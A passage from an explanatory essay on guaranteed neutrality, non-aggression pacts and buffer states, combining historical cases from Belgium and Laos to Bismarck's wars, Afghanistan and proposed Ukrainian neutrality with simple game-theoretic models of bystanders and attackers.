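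But the August 2 promise covered only a German naval attack on the French coast or French shipping, and Germany offered to keep its fleet away. A week before the invasion, the colonial secretary had counted eleven like-minded ministers, in a Cabinet of nineteen, who might bring down the government to keep Britain out of the war. Most of them dropped their opposition in early August, and Young argues that anger at German behavior toward Belgium helped change their minds. Four ministers resigned, but two of them withdrew their resignations.

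If Germany had gone around Belgium, the Cabinet might well have split. One minister, Herbert Samuel, expected that a coalition or Conservative government would then take over and go to war, and the Conservative leaders had already offered Asquith their support for helping France. So Britain would probably have fought, but later and less united. A delay of weeks could have mattered a great deal, since the German plan depended on a quick victory.

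If Newton is right, the guarantee did less harm than it seems, because Britain would have entered the war anyway. It would also have been a weaker deterrent, because Germany could not have kept Britain out by respecting it.

### Switzerland, Austria and Laos

Belgium's neutrality lasted for 75 years after 1839, which is a respectable record. Three other cases help to show what such arrangements need.

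| | Switzerland, 1815 | Austria, 1955 | Laos, 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders promised | To recognize its neutrality and guarantee its territory | To recognize its neutrality | To respect its neutrality and consult if anyone violated it |
| Did every neighbor prefer neutrality to a rival's control? | Yes, for most of the period | Yes, on balance | Yes, but North Vietnam wanted its own troops there |
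| Could the neutral defend itself? | Yes, with mountains and a large militia | Only against limited incursions | No |
| Could outsiders see violations? | Yes | Yes | Often not, and inspectors could not agree on findings |
| Was it united at home? | Mostly, after a short civil war in 1847 | Yes | No, three factions had their own armies |

France and Austria each wanted to keep the other from controlling the Alpine passes, and Swiss neutrality did that for both. The guarantee behind it was weak. Stanley said in 1867 that if all Europe combined against Switzerland, Britain would hardly feel bound to fight the world. In the early decades, the greatest danger came from within Switzerland. Catholic and Protestant cantons fought a civil war in 1847, and several of the powers considered intervening, but the war ended in less than a month, before they could agree on what to do.

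Austria stayed neutral without any outside guarantee. American, British, French and Soviet troops had occupied it since 1945. In April 1955 its leaders told the Soviet government that Austria would follow the Swiss model, and in May the four powers signed a treaty to withdraw. The Austrian parliament adopted permanent neutrality on October 26, after the withdrawal deadline, so that it would count as the country's own choice. NATO lost its direct land route between West Germany and Italy, and the Soviet Union gave up its zone around Vienna, but each got the other's soldiers out of Austria. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, Austria posted troops along the border with orders to disarm any soldiers who crossed. Its main parties governed together and agreed on neutrality, so neither Washington nor Moscow had an obvious faction to back.

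Of these cases, the agreement on Laos's neutrality had the most signatories and the worst result. North Vietnam had been arming the communist Pathet Lao guerrillas since 1959, and by 1960 the guerrillas threatened the royal government. President Kennedy considered sending American combat troops but accepted neutrality instead, as *Kennedy and Khrushchev agree on neutrality for Laos* recounts. His negotiator, Averell Harriman, wanted Laos and Cambodia to separate Thailand from Vietnam, according to *The Unraveling of the 1962 Geneva Accord*. After more than a year of talks, fourteen countries, including Laos, signed the agreement in July 1962.

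The agreement to neutralize Laos failed almost at once. All foreign troops had to leave through checkpoints by October 7. The United States withdrew its 666 military advisers, but inspectors counted only 40 of several thousand North Vietnamese soldiers leaving. North Vietnam benefited from keeping the United States out of Laos, but withdrawing its own troops would have meant giving up the supply route through eastern Laos, later known as the Ho Chi Minh Trail, that it needed for its war in South Vietnam.

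The inspectors came from India, Canada and communist Poland. They could open an investigation by majority vote, but findings on the most important violations had to be unanimous. They also needed the cooperation of a Laotian government in which a neutralist party, the right and the Pathet Lao all held ministries. In April 1963 an assassin killed the foreign minister, and the Pathet Lao ministers soon left the capital. The CIA was by then secretly supplying an army of Hmong villagers. Each side could cite the other's violations to excuse its own, and from 1964 to 1973 American aircraft dropped about two million tons of bombs on Laos.

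A stronger guarantee might have made this worse. If the signatories had promised to fight, the United States would have had a treaty duty to attack North Vietnam in 1962, with China and the Soviet Union among the other guarantors. The treaty required them only to consult, which avoided that danger but left Laos a battlefield. As in the Dutch cases, the neighbors' own interests seem to have mattered more than the legal promises.

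### The argument over a neutral Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine discussed guaranteed neutrality for Ukraine within weeks of the full-scale invasion in 2022. Under an outline from talks in Istanbul on March 29, Ukraine would have become permanently neutral, with no alliances, nuclear weapons or foreign bases, though it could have joined the European Union. The guarantors were to include the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia. If Ukraine were attacked, the guarantors would consult for no more than three days and then help by closing the airspace, supplying weapons or sending troops.

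The outline was more specific than the Belgian treaty of 1839. In April, Russia asked for a clause under which the guarantors would act only if all of them agreed. Russia was to be a guarantor, so it could have vetoed help against a Russian attack. Houghton had objected to the Luxembourg guarantee for the same reason in 1867.

The two sides also disagreed on the size of Ukraine's army, with Russia proposing a limit of 85,000 soldiers and Ukraine 250,000. The talks lapsed that spring, after Russian forces retreated from Kyiv and left behind evidence of massacres. Participants still disagree about how close they came to a deal and whether Western governments would have signed it.

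Supporters of neutrality start from Russia's stated fear of NATO. Responsible Statecraft's *How to prevent another disastrous war in the 'in-between' states* (2026) argues that NATO's enlargement convinced the Kremlin that the West aimed to erode Russian power, and made Russia more determined to push back. It calls for a new American policy toward the countries between NATO and Russia. If NATO is Russia's real worry, a neutral Ukraine would remove a motive for war. A guarantee would be a safeguard in case Russia wants more than it admits. Neutrality could also suit Western governments that have armed Ukraine but kept their own armies out of the war.

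Ukraine has already tried something close to guaranteed neutrality. When it gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but neither the United States nor Britain promised to fight for them. Ukrainian law ruled out joining military alliances when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Valeriy Chaly, a former Ukrainian ambassador to Washington, treats permanent neutrality as a Kremlin scenario. In Chalyy (2026), *Постійний нейтралітет*, he accuses many Europeans of wanting to leave Ukraine as an eternal buffer zone, meant only to hold back invasions from the northeast.

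CEPA's *Spheres of Influence Won't Help the US* (2026) argues that when great powers divide the world into zones, they deny smaller nations a say in their own future, and that many of those nations will refuse to comply. Austria's leaders negotiated their country's neutrality themselves, with the support of most Austrians. If Ukrainians accepted neutrality only under bombardment, it would have weaker support, and a later government might try to abandon it.

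The first of the four questions is the hardest for Ukraine. Its army is large, satellites would quickly spot another invasion, and the war has united most Ukrainians against Russian control. But nobody can establish whether Russia would settle for a neutral Ukraine if it thought it could have an obedient one. Limiting Ukraine's army to 85,000 soldiers would make Russia more tempted to seek control.

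The latest talks, which Russia, Ukraine and the United States held in Abu Dhabi on November 10 and 11, 2026, have not resolved this. *Peace Talks or a New Map of Europe?* (Lippold, 2026) describes them as the first direct talks in nine months. Territory remained the main deadlock, with Russia demanding all of Ukraine's Donbas region, including land it has not captured. *Russia demands talks on crippling NATO before Ukraine ceasefire* (YAC News, 2026) reported that Russia also wanted to discuss pulling NATO back to its 1997 positions before any ceasefire. Such a pullback would affect far more countries than Ukraine.

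The American position has been less clear. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said US negotiators had asked whether Ukraine would leave Donbas in return for NATO membership, though Secretary of State Marco Rubio privately called membership unrealistic, according to YAC News' *U.S. sought Donbas withdrawal for NATO seat, Zelenskyy says* (2026). Later in November the US team proposed collective defense on NATO's model but outside the alliance. NV's *Trump team's NATO-style Ukraine security proposal raises cautious hopes in Europe* (2026) reported that some European allies welcomed this but feared it would require concessions to Russia. Washington wants an agreement by January 2027, according to UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026).

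*Расторгнуть контакт* (Rublev and Fenin 2026) reported on November 24 that Russia opposes foreign troops in Ukraine and any form of NATO presence there. If Russia succeeds in keeping them out, guarantors would have to send their forces after an attack had begun. Britain was in that position in 1914, and its army first fought the Germans in Belgium on August 23, three days after Brussels fell.

On December 4, Ukraine, the EU, European governments and NATO called security guarantees an important part of a settlement, but their statement did not list what each country would do. The next day the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, repeated in Doha that Ukraine joining NATO was unacceptable. Savenko (2026), in *Москва отвергает вступление Украины в НАТО, какими могут быть гарантии безопасности*, suggests judging any draft by who takes on the obligation, what they must do and what event triggers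 it. As of December 6, the negotiators had not published an agreement on any of these points. Even a draft that settles all three could leave a gap in protection, because a ceasefire can start on a fixed day while guarantors may need months to ratify their treaties.

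## Limited aims and promises to bystanders

An attacker can also try to persuade bystanders to stay out of the war. Before invading Borland, Ardia can limit its aim to the mining valley, tell Cassia that it wants nothing else, and offer Cassia a treaty. In a non-aggression pact, two states promise not to attack each other. Many such treaties also include a neutrality pact.

If Cassia believes Ardia and stays out, the war remains small. But Ardia may be willing to start the war only because it expects Cassia to stay out.

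### Why an attacker asks for less

Suzanne Werner (2000), in *Deterring Intervention*, argued that an attacker can deter a victim's friends from intervening, whereas deterrence usually means that the friends threaten the attacker. She argued that the attacker can do this by lowering the stakes, since a bystander suffers less if the victim loses a valley than if the victim ceases to exist.

Suppose Ardia values all of Borland at 100 and the valley at 40. Ardia has an 80% chance of beating Borland if Cassia stays out, but only a 20% chance if Cassia joins Borland's side. Cassia would fight to save Borland but not to save the valley. Demanding everything is worth 20 to Ardia on average, and demanding the valley is worth 32, before subtracting losses from the fighting. So Ardia demands only the valley, even though it would like the whole country.

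Ardia's moderation therefore shows that it takes Cassia seriously, but not that it would be content with the valley. Ardia may be stronger once it holds the valley, and Borland will be less useful as an ally, so Ardia's promise to stop there faces a commitment problem.

### Prussia's wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870

Bismarck fought three wars in seven years without any other great power joining on the enemy's side. This was easier because the Crimean War had weakened the Concert of Europe and left Austria and Russia on bad terms. He also worked to keep out each state that might have interfered.

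| War | Possible intervener | What Prussia told or offered it | What else kept it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1864 | Austria | A joint campaign and a share of the conquests | It did not want Prussia to lead Germany alone |
| | Britain | Prussia was enforcing Denmark's own treaty promises and would keep the Danish monarchy whole | A small army and no ally on the continent |
| | Russia | Help against Polish rebels the year before | Weakness after the Crimean War |
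| Austria, 1866 | France | Hints of territory, then a promise to stop at the river Main | It expected a long war that it could settle on its own terms |
| | Russia | After the main battle, a special envoy and hints of support over the Black Sea | Its grudge against Austria |
| France, 1870 | Russia | Support for ending the ban on its Black Sea fleet | It preferred a Prussian victory to an Austrian revival |
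| | Austria | Little, but Russia threatened to mobilize if Austria did | Hungarian opposition and quick Prussian victories |
| | Britain | The treaty protecting Belgium | No wish to fight for France |

In 1864 the quarrel was over Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies under the Danish king. Denmark had made promises to Prussia and Austria about Schleswig, and its new constitution broke them. Bismarck based his legal case on this. On January 31 Prussia and Austria told the other powers that they still accepted the Danish monarchy's integrity, and the next day they invaded. Lord Palmerston, by then Britain's prime minister, had said in 1863 that anyone who attacked Denmark would find it did not stand alone. The Danes relied too heavily on his statement and refused to compromise at a conference in London. Britain decided not to fight. In October Denmark gave up both duchies and the smaller duchy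 of Lauenburg, with about a million of the monarchy's 2.6 million people.

Two years later Prussia fought Austria, its partner in the Danish war. Bismarck had met Napoleon III at Biarritz in October 1865 and talked about compensation for France without committing himself. He also promised Venetia to Italy if it attacked Austria from the south, so this war was localized only in the sense that the other great powers stayed out. Prussia won the decisive battle at Königgrätz on July 3, 1866, less than three weeks after the fighting began.

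The Prussian king wanted Austrian land. Bismarck feared that France or Russia would step in if the war dragged on, so he pressed the king into a quick peace in which Prussia took no Austrian land. Prussia instead annexed several north German states and left those south of the Main independent. When France asked for its reward, Bismarck stalled. During these talks, France proposed to annex Belgium, and Bismarck leaked the proposal in 1870.

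In July 1870 Bismarck shortened a telegram about a meeting between the Prussian king and the French ambassador so that it read like an exchange of insults. France declared war, which made Prussia look like the defender and brought in the south German states under defensive treaties. Prussia demanded Alsace and part of Lorraine after the early victories, by which time the bystanders had mostly made up their minds.

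The value of a Prussian assurance depended on who received it. Austria helped Prussia in 1864, and Prussia attacked it next. France stood aside in 1866 and was at war with Prussia four years later. Historians disagree about how much of this Bismarck planned. But staying out did Britain and Russia no harm for a generation or more, and Russia got its fleet back.

### Is the bystander next?

Che and colleagues built a model of the choice that faced France in 1866. In the invented example, only Ardia knows how much it wants Borland and how much it wants Cassia. Everyone knows that it wants Borland at least as much as it wants Cassia, and everyone knows the other quantities.

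| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *b*₁ | What Borland is worth to Ardia | Between 0 and 1 |
| *b*₂ | What Cassia is worth to Ardia | Between 0 and *b*₁ |
| *c* | Ardia's cost of attacking one country, including damage to its reputation | 0.2 |
| ℓ | A country's loss if Ardia conquers it | 1 |
| *d* | A country's cost of fighting | 0.4 |
| *p*₁ | Ardia's chance of beating a country that fights alone | 0.8 |
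| *p*₂ | Ardia's chance of beating both together | 0.2 |
| φ | The chance that Cassia is next, given the attack on Borland | Worked out below |
| γ | The penalty for breaking a treaty | 0.1 |

Ardia first decides whether to attack Borland. If attacked, Borland surrenders or fights. If Borland fights, Cassia sees this and decides whether to join it. Unless Borland and Cassia have fought together, Ardia can then attack Cassia, which must surrender or fight alone.

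A country that fights beside its neighbor expects to lose *p*₂ℓ + *d*, or 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If it surrenders, it loses 1. If it fights alone, it expects to lose *p*₁ℓ + *d*, or 1.2, so a country without help surrenders. Cassia decides after seeing Borland fight, so it doesn't risk joining only to find that Borland has surrendered. It would join if it knew it was Ardia's next target, so only doubt about Ardia's aims can keep it out.

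Suppose Ardia expects Cassia to stay out and Borland therefore to surrender. Ardia attacks Borland whenever *b*₁ is at least *c*, and goes on to Cassia whenever *b*₂ is at least *c*. Seeing the first attack, Cassia works out φ, the chance that *b*₂ is at least *c* given that *b*₁ is. It stays out if

φℓ ≤ *p*₂ℓ + *d*.

The left side is the chance of being next multiplied by the loss from conquest, and the right side is the loss from joining. With the numbers above, Cassia stays out if φ is at most 0.6.

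φ depends on how likely the different values of *b*₁ and *b*₂ are. In the uniform version of the model, *b*₁ is the larger and *b*₂ the smaller of two independent draws, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that both draws are at least 0.2 is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability that at least one reaches 0.2 is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. So φ is 0.64 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.67, and Cassia joins.

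Ardia must then expect to fight both countries. Attacking is worthwhile only if *p*₂(*b*₁ + *b*₂) is at least 2*c*, which here means 0.2 × (*b*₁ + *b*₂) ≥ 0.4. The two values would have to add up to 2, their maximum, and the chance of this is zero, so Ardia does not attack.

### Why a costlier attack can look less threatening

In the model, raising the cost of an attack can make an attack more likely. Suppose *c* rises from 0.2 to 0.3, perhaps because other governments threaten sanctions. Both values are now at least 0.3 with probability 0.49, and at least one is with probability 0.91, so φ falls to about 0.54. Because this is below 0.6, Cassia stays out. Borland will then surrender, and the chance of an attack on it rises from zero to 91%.

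When attacking has few downsides, almost any attacker would find both Borland and Cassia worth taking, so an attack on Borland should alarm Cassia. When attacking has serious downsides, Ardia must want Borland a great deal to go ahead, and few attackers want two countries that much. Cassia can then reasonably conclude that Ardia has some special reason for attacking Borland. Che and colleagues suggest Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 as an example. It was a shocking breach of a strong norm, and Russia presented it as a historical exception.

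The jump occurs at a cost of 0.25. Above that, higher costs reduce attacks again, though slowly. The 91% also assumes the victims settle into the pattern that suits Ardia best. If they sometimes resist together and Ardia cannot be sure what they will do, the chance of an attack at a cost of 0.3 is about 80%, and roughly one attack in five meets a joint defense.

A publicly known grievance against Borland has a similar effect because it gives Ardia a reason to attack that does not apply to Cassia. Speeches about the grievance can help too. In the model, what the attacker reveals is always true, but real attackers lie. In September 1938 Hitler called the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, his last territorial claim in Europe, but six months later his army occupied Prague.

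### A neutrality treaty that brings on a war

The attack cost is again 0.2, at which no attack occurs. Ardia and Cassia now sign a treaty under which Ardia incurs a penalty of 0.1 if it attacks Cassia, and Cassia incurs the same penalty if it joins a war against Ardia.

| | Without the treaty | With the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Cassia at which Ardia would attack it | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
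| Chance that Cassia is next, if Borland surrenders | 0.64 ÷ 0.96 = 0.67 | 0.49 ÷ 0.96 = 0.51 |
| Cassia's expected loss from joining | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Cassia's choice | Join | Stay out |
| Chance that Ardia attacks Borland | 0 | 0.96 |
| Chance that Ardia later attacks Cassia | 0 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

The treaty makes Cassia a less attractive target but still leaves it far worse off. Cassia had been safe because Ardia expected to fight two countries at once, and Cassia gave up that protection by signing. Raising the penalty to 0.5 would cut the chance of an attack on Cassia to 9%, but the chance of an attack on Borland would stay at 96% whatever the penalty.

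Either half of the treaty would be enough to keep Cassia out in this example. If only Ardia faced a penalty, Cassia would compare 0.51 with 0.6 and stay out. If only Cassia faced one, it would compare 0.67 with 0.7 and stay out, but Ardia would then attack it with probability 0.64. Of the three treaties, the one that Cassia honors and Ardia ignores is therefore the worst for Cassia.

The figures depend on several assumptions and are not forecasts. Without a treaty, the attack rate falls to exactly zero partly because of the numbers chosen. At an attack cost of 0.15, Ardia would attack 12.5% of the time even against a joint defense. The treaty would raise that to about 98%, so its effect would still be large.

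The choice of equilibrium matters more, because the treaty makes it possible for Cassia to stay out but does not guarantee it. An equilibrium is a set of plans in which nobody gains by changing their own plan alone, and a game can have several. The 0.96 comes from the equilibrium that is best for the attacker. In another equilibrium under the same treaty, Cassia would take any attack as proof that Ardia wants both countries, so it would break the treaty and fight. Ardia, knowing this, would leave Borland alone.

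The model also assumes that Ardia can reach Cassia even if Borland fights and wins. In an appendix, Che and colleagues let Ardia go on to Cassia only if it first defeats Borland. The danger to Cassia from letting Borland fight alone is then 0.8 × 0.67, or 0.53, and Cassia stays out even without a treaty. In that version the treaty does Borland no extra harm and cuts Cassia's risk from 64% to 49%. A neutrality pact therefore does harm when the bystander would otherwise have fought, which is often the hardest thing to establish about a real pact.

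### Do neutrality pacts make disputes likelier?

Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, tested whether treaties with outside states affect how likely one state is to begin a militarized dispute with another, meaning that it threatens, displays or uses force. The study examined pairs of states in each year from 1816 to 1944. It separated treaties by what the outsider had promised, because a promise to defend the target should have the opposite effect from a promise to leave the challenger alone.

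A challenger with a relevant promise of neutrality from an outside state was roughly 50 percent more likely to start a dispute. A promise to defend the target made a dispute about 25 percent less likely. Both changes are relative to a low base rate, since most pairs of states have no dispute in most years.

The direction of the result fits the model, but selection bias could also explain it, since a government planning an attack has a strong reason to collect promises of neutrality first. The outcome measured is also a dispute rather than a war, and most disputes never become wars. I still put some weight on the result, because a planner would be unlikely to collect such promises unless they were useful.

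### The German–Soviet pact of 1939

Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact in Moscow on August 23, 1939. Each promised not to support a third power at war with the other. Most earlier Soviet pacts let a party withdraw if its partner attacked someone else, but this one had no such clause, and Germany invaded Poland nine days later.

Che and colleagues offer the Nazi-Soviet pact as an analogy because it made Germany's attack on Poland easier to see as a limited war, and so weakened the inference that the Soviet Union was next. The analogy is loose, since Poland fought instead of surrendering and Stalin stood to gain from the war. A secret protocol gave him eastern Poland and a free hand in much of the Baltic region, and on September 17 his own army invaded Poland. The pact therefore changed his incentives at least as much as his beliefs.

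It is also unclear whether the Soviet Union would have fought for Poland without its pact with Germany. Soviet talks with Britain and France had stalled in August 1939, largely because Poland would not let Soviet troops onto its territory. In April, months before the pact, Hitler had told his generals to be ready to attack by September 1. The pact spared him the risk of a second large enemy in the east, but it did not localize the war, since Britain and France declared war on September 3.

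The pact served Germany well for almost two years. The German army could turn west and defeat France in 1940 with little to fear from the east. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941, it no longer had a French army to fight in the west. Stalin had dismissed repeated warnings of the invasion as disinformation or provocation. About 27 million Soviet citizens died in the war.

By contrast, the Soviet Union and Japan promised each other neutrality in April 1941 and kept out of each other's wars until August 1945. Japan even let Soviet ships carry American supplies for the Soviet army across the Pacific. Both governments had all the fighting they could manage elsewhere, so each wanted the pact to last. Stalin broke with Japan once Germany's surrender had freed Soviet forces to fight in Asia.

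### When staying out is right

A bystander can have good reason to stay out of a war. In the treaty example, Ardia attacks Borland in 96 cases out of 100 and stops there in 47 of them. In those 47, joining would have put Cassia in a war it could have avoided. Once Ardia has attacked, Cassia doesn't know which case it is in, but it expects to lose 0.51 by staying out and 0.7 by joining, so staying out is the better choice.

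If Cassia made a mistake, it was earlier, when it let Ardia know that it would abstain. Containing a war conflicts with deterring it. Every bystander that stays out of a war helps to keep it small, but the expectation that bystanders will stay out makes a war more attractive to start. A government cannot easily contain one war and deter the next, because a potential attacker will look at what it did last time.

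How much this matters depends on the attacker. If Ardia wants only the valley, and would fight Cassia too to get it, a threat from Cassia would make the war larger. If Ardia would have given up at the prospect of a second enemy, Borland loses the valley because of Cassia's promise. Governments rarely know which kind of attacker they face. An army that halts when it could have gone on gives something up, so its restraint is better evidence of limited aims than an announcement. Prussia showed such restraint in 1866 when it took no land from Austria, but this was good evidence only about its aims toward Austria, and France would have been unwise to take comfort from it.

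### Russia's suggestion to NATO members

At a conference in Moscow in November 2026, the senior Russian diplomat Alexey Drobinin described three kinds of security agreement. The first was a mutual defense treaty, like Russia's with Belarus and North Korea. The second was a promise not to help the other side's opponents in the event of aggression, like Russia's agreement with Iran. The third was a non-aggression pact. According to Federalna's *Rusija otvorila mogućnost sklapanja sporazuma o uzajamnom nenapadanju s članicama NATO-a* (2026), he said Russia could reach such agreements with individual NATO members, which might receive additional Russian guarantees in return.

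NATO members make the opposite kind of promise. They agree to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, which in the model amounts to a penalty for staying out. At the attack cost of 0.3, Cassia would abstain, because staying out would cost it 0.54 and joining would cost 0.6. If breaking a promise to defend Borland added 0.1 to the cost of staying out, that cost would rise to 0.64, so Cassia would join and Ardia would not attack. If Cassia also signed a pact with Ardia that added 0.1 to the cost of joining, the two penalties would cancel and Cassia would again stay out, even if it placed no value on Ardia's promise.

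A real pact might not bind a member so tightly. A simple promise not to attack Russia would not necessarily stop a country from defending an ally that Russia has attacked, and the NATO treaty already forbids members to make conflicting agreements. EUalive's *Russia floats bilateral non-aggression pacts with individual NATO members* (2026) nevertheless judged the idea a meaningful potential threat to the alliance. A signatory could face pressure to limit its help, and the NATO treaty leaves room for this because it lets each member decide what action an attack requires. Doubt among the other members would also weaken deterrence.

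Such pacts might calm a border where both sides fear attack. But another promise from Russia would add little reassurance, because the UN Charter already bars it from attacking NATO members and it broke its 1994 promise to respect Ukraine's borders. The wording on third parties would matter most. A pact that expressly preserved each member's duty to defend the others would do NATO little harm, but Russia would have less reason to offer it. EUalive reported that, as of November 12, Russian officials had not named any member they had approached and there was no sign of negotiations.

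## Buffer states and demilitarized zones

An assurance keeps a bystander out of a war only if the bystander believes it. Rivals can also put land between their armies, which slows a surprise attack and makes patrols less likely to start shooting at each other. But people live on most of that land, and they take on much of the risk.

### What makes a state a buffer

*Titans that Clash and a State that Buffers* (Doğan, Karagözoğlu and colleagues, 2022) draws three properties of a buffer state from earlier definitions: it lies between two rivals, is weaker than either, and does not act under the influence of either. A satellite may lie in the same place, but one of the rivals controls it, as Moscow controlled communist Poland after 1945. A satellite gives its patron more room to defend itself, but it also brings the patron's army up to the other rival's border.

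Neutrality is a legal status, while a buffer state is defined mostly by its location. Ireland stayed neutral in the Second World War without lying between the two sides, and a buffer state need not declare itself neutral. Belgium was both after 1839. Unlike a buffer state, a demilitarized zone usually belongs to the states on either side and has no government of its own that could collapse or change sides.

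### Afghanistan between two empires

Writers first used the term "buffer state" in the late nineteenth century to describe Afghanistan. Britain ruled India to the southeast, and Russia was conquering Central Asia to the north. British officials feared that a Russian army in Afghanistan could invade India or encourage a revolt there.

Britain first tried to control Afghanistan. In 1839 its army took Kabul and restored a former king. The Afghans rebelled two years later, and in January 1842 about 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 camp followers left Kabul for the nearest British garrison. Almost all died or were captured on the way. Britain invaded again in 1878, after the amir, the Afghan ruler, had received a Russian mission and turned back a British one. Afghan soldiers killed the British envoy in Kabul, and an Afghan army beat a British brigade at Maiwand in 1880.

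Britain won that second war but decided not to stay. It recognized a new amir, Abdur Rahman Khan, paid him a large subsidy, and left him to govern on condition that he dealt with other powers only through Britain. Afghanistan did not quite fit the definition of a buffer, because it did not control its own foreign policy until 1919. But no British army stood on Russia's new frontier, which probably mattered most to Russia.

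The arrangement nearly failed in March 1885, when Russian troops attacked an Afghan force at the oasis of Panjdeh, where nobody had marked the border, and killed several hundred men. Gladstone, then prime minister, asked Parliament for £11 million, more than half of it to prepare for a possible war with Russia. The amir, who was visiting the British viceroy in India, played down the loss because he did not want the two empires to fight on his land. Russia kept Panjdeh, the Afghans kept a mountain pass that Russia had also wanted, and a joint commission marked the border.

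In 1895 Britain and Russia agreed that Afghanistan would hold the Wakhan corridor, a strip of high mountain valleys less than 20 kilometers wide in places, so that their empires would not touch. In 1907 Britain promised not to annex or occupy Afghanistan, and Russia accepted that the country lay outside its sphere of influence. Neither consulted the amir about the 1907 agreement, and he refused to approve it.

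Britain and Russia never fought each other in Central Asia, but the Afghans suffered as the buffer between them. Britain invaded their country twice, and foreigners drew its borders, including one through the middle of the Pashtun lands.

### Poland, divided by its neighbors

Eighteenth-century Poland lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria. It was mostly flat, its army was small, and a single deputy could veto the work of an entire session of its parliament. Foreign governments paid deputies to use this veto.

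By 1771 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was threatening to intervene to limit its gains. Frederick II of Prussia suggested that all three powers take land from Poland instead. In 1772 they took nearly a third of the country. The Poles adopted a much stronger constitution in 1791. Russia invaded the next year, and then Russia and Prussia each took another share. The three powers divided the rest in 1795, after a Polish uprising.

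The first partition of Poland probably prevented a war between Austria and Russia. In a sense it localized the conflict, but all the territory the neighbors gained came from Poland. Each neighbor could accept the others' gains because it was gaining too. Afghanistan was harder to divide this way because neither Britain nor Russia expected to hold its part easily.

Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland again in 1939. Their armies then faced each other along a common border, and Germany attacked across it less than two years later.

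### A model of when rivals leave a buffer alone

Doğan and colleagues built what they believe is the first game-theoretic model of a buffer state. In the model, a passive state lies between two aggressive states, which can reach each other only through it. Suppose that Borland is now the passive state between Ardia and Cassia. Ardia and Cassia are each worth 4 to their own governments, and Borland is worth 2 to whoever holds it.

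The game has two stages. First, Ardia and Cassia each decide whether to attack Borland. If neither does, or if the attack fails, the game ends and everyone keeps what they had. If Ardia captures Borland, Ardia and Cassia then decide whether to attack each other. Declaring this second war reduces that state's payoff by 0.5, and the winner takes all three territories, worth 10 in total.

In the second war, each side chooses how much effort to put into fighting. Its chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and each unit of effort has a price. If *c*ₐ is Ardia's price and *c*ᵦ is Cassia's, and both choose their best level of effort, then Ardia's expected payoff is

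(*c*ᵦ ÷ (*c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ))² × 10.

Cassia's is the same with *c*ₐ on top. Whichever of them declared the war also subtracts 0.5.

Suppose that capturing Borland leaves Ardia needing three times as many resources as Cassia per unit of effort. Ardia then has a 25% chance of winning. It wins 2.5 on average and spends 1.875 on fighting, which leaves 0.625. Cassia wins 7.5 on average, spends 1.875 on fighting and loses 0.5 by declaring war, which leaves 5.125. That is more than the 4 it would have if it stayed at peace, so Cassia attacks. Ardia expects this and prefers the 4 it already has.

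| | Capture makes fighting three times as expensive for Ardia as for Cassia | Both pay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cassia's payoff if it attacks after Ardia takes Borland | 5.125 | 2 |
| Cassia's payoff if it waits | 4 | 4 |
| Cassia's choice | Attack | Wait |
| Ardia's payoff from taking Borland | 0.625 | 6 |
| Ardia's payoff from leaving Borland alone | 4 | 4 |
| What happens to Borland | Both rivals leave it alone | A rival attacks it |

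Borland is safe in the first case because taking it would weaken the captor enough for its rival to attack. This happens once the captor's price is slightly more than double its rival's. At exactly double, Cassia would get 3.94 by attacking and 4 by waiting, so Ardia could keep Borland.

Real conquests can weaken the conqueror, who loses soldiers in the attack, has to supply the rest over longer distances, and may need a large garrison to hold down the population. Britain had all three problems in Afghanistan. If conquest instead made further fighting easier, for example by giving the conqueror factories or better ground, taking Borland would have no downside and at least one rival would always attack.

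Borland's protection resembles a great-power guarantee from Cassia, but Cassia has promised nothing and would fight only because it expects to gain. Borland would be no better off afterward, since Cassia would keep it.

Increasing the losses from a war between the big states can therefore be bad for the buffer. If Cassia lost 2 instead of 0.5 by declaring war on Ardia, it would expect 3.625 from attacking and would wait. Ardia could then take Borland safely. Nuclear weapons may have this effect, since a rival that fears nuclear war is less likely to fight over a third country.

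The buffer's safety also depends on the value of the outer territories. Suppose the buffer is worth 100, a captor must spend twice as much as its rival to fight equally hard, and the cost of declaring war is negligible. The buffer is then safe if each outer territory is worth between about 14 and 400. Below 14, the rivals have so little to lose at home that taking the buffer is worth the risk of war. Above 400, the rival would not risk its own territory to punish the captor.

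Doğan and colleagues ran the model on 60,000 combinations of values. The buffer was safe in 25% of them. In 43%, a rival attacked the buffer but its capture would not lead to war between the big states, and in 32% it would. These shares depend on the values they chose, so they are not estimates of how often real buffers survive. Their example of peaceful absorption is the Far Eastern Republic, a buffer between Soviet Russia and Japan that Russia annexed in 1922 without a war with Japan. Their example of absorption followed by war is the Dulkadirid state, a small state between the Ottoman Empire and the Mamluk Sultanate. The Ottoman sultan Selim I conquered it and then the Mamluks.

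The model leaves out some important possibilities. Borland cannot arm itself, find an ally or play one neighbor against the other, as Abdur Rahman did with some skill. Ardia and Cassia also cannot agree to split Borland between them, as Poland's neighbors did until Poland disappeared.

### Buffer states die more often

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) was the first systematic study of why states cease to exist. Fazal used event history analysis, which follows each state over time and estimates how its characteristics affect its risk of dying, given that it has survived so far. Buffer states were significantly more likely to die than other states, even after controlling for their power and alliances. Power had only a tenuous relationship with survival.

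Fazal explains this as a commitment problem. Both rivals might be content to leave the buffer alone, but each fears the other will conquer it and gain strength and a better position. Neither can credibly promise not to invade, so each has a reason to do it first.

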